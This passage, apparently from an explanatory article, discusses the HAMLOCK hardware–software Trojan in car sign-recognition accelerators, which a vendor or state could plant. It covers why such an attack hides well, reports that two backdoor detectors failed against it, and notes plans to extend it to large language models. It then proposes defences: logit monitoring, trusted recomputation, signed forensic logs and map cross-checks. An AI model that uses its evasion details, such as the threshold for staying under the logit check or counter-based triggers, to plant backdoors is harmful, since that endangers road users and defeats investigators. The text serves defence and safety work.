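Warnecke and colleagues accept that their attacker needs significant capabilities, but argue that states and multinational corporations have them. They consider the threat especially realistic in military and aerospace systems. They also cite the European Chips Act and the US CHIPS and Science Act, which support domestic chip production, as signs that governments take supply-chain attacks seriously. These laws are evidence of concern, but they also have economic aims and do not show that an attack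 has taken place.

The attack can be easier than its number of steps suggests, because a vendor that supplies the accelerator, compiles the model and provides updates already does most of what an outside attacker would find difficult. A state could pressure such a vendor or place an employee there.

An attacker may choose a joint attack over a simpler malicious update because it is easier to hide. A malicious update changes files that an investigator can compare with the originals, while a joint attack can leave the model file unchanged and look like an ordinary mistake. An attacker could also prepare many devices and decide years later which ones to use.

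Ordinary drivers therefore probably face little risk from joint attacks at present. The threat is more serious for military systems and for vehicles that carry likely targets of a foreign state, because the attacker has more to gain and more reason to hide the cause. Joint attacks may also threaten more than image classifiers. HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security that the trigger mechanism should also work on large language models running on FPGA and ASIC accelerators, and that the team is developing such attacks.

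### Bhunia's proposed defence

In the defence Bhunia outlined to Help Net Security in June 2026, the owner would verify the manufactured chip to find any malicious circuit, "however minute", and then monitor the device for anomalies during use. Bhunia considers tracking the model's internal behaviour while it runs very effective.

The hardware part of the attack is difficult to detect because the circuit may be too small to show up in power measurements, and imaging destroys the chip. A carmaker could image a sample of chips from each batch, but not the chips it installs in its cars.

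Monitoring could cover every car, but its success depends on what the monitor examines. TED and IBD-PSC, two detectors with access to the model's internals, did no better than guessing on HAMLOCK's edited model.

A more promising monitor would recompute the last layer on a trusted processor, which would reveal when the chip's answer doesn't match the network's internal activations.

A monitor that needs even less computation could check whether any logit is above its normal range. HAMLOCK's payload circuit adds 1.1 times the largest logit seen on a set of clean pictures, so the raised logit would exceed that maximum unless its original value was below about -0.1 times the maximum. An attacker who expected this check could use a smaller increase that still changed the answer. The manufacturer would also need to run the monitor on hardware that the accelerator's vendor does not control.

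### What the car should record

Regulation 155 requires "data forensic capability", meaning that investigators must be able to analyse an attack afterwards. It does not list the data a car must save. A manufacturer might save network messages and error codes, which would do little to explain a misread sign.

A log for joint attacks would need the items below. The sizes assume 30 pictures a second, 120,000 bytes per picture and 43 one-byte scores.

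| What to save | What it would help with | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The scaled pictures from the last 30 seconds | Finding the sticker and repeating the test | 108 megabytes |
| All the scores for every picture | Comparing the chip with a trusted copy of the model | About 4.6 megabytes an hour |
| Digests of the model file and any FPGA configuration at each start | Finding out which versions were running, and whether someone had changed them | 64 bytes per start |
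| The date, mileage and number of predictions since the last start | Recreating the conditions for a delayed trigger | A few bytes per picture |

The car can keep overwriting old pictures until a crash or emergency braking, so it does not need to store a whole journey. A trusted processor should save each picture before it reaches the accelerator and sign the log so that any change can be detected.

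The last row matters because playing back 30 seconds of pictures might not set off a trigger that activates only after a certain number of predictions. If the log shows that the chip had made 200,000 predictions since the car started, an investigator can run that many ordinary pictures through the chip before the playback, which takes just under two hours at 30 pictures a second. For a trigger that depends on the date, the investigator can set the car's clock to the time of the crash.

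Investigators should also keep the original chip and avoid updating it. If its Trojan uses a permanent counter, the count may already have passed the activation threshold, whereas a replacement chip would start from zero and produce correct outputs.

### Falling back safely

A log helps only after an accident, so the car also needs a way to limit the harm from a wrong answer. It could, for example, check the sign reader's output against an independent source, such as a map. Regulation 155 suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks that manipulate sensors or transmitted data.

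If the map shows a stop sign where the chip has detected a speed limit sign, the car can slow down and prompt the driver to take over. It can do this without identifying whether the cause is a Trojan, dirt on the camera or a misclassification by the neural network. This works only if the other source is independent, because a second camera with the same accelerator could produce the same error.

Maps also go out of date and may not include temporary signs at roadworks. If the car slowed at every disagreement with the map, drivers might start to ignore its warnings, and sudden braking could cause accidents. The manufacturer could reserve the strongest response for cases where an error would be most dangerous, such as a missed stop sign at a junction, and record the others for later checking.
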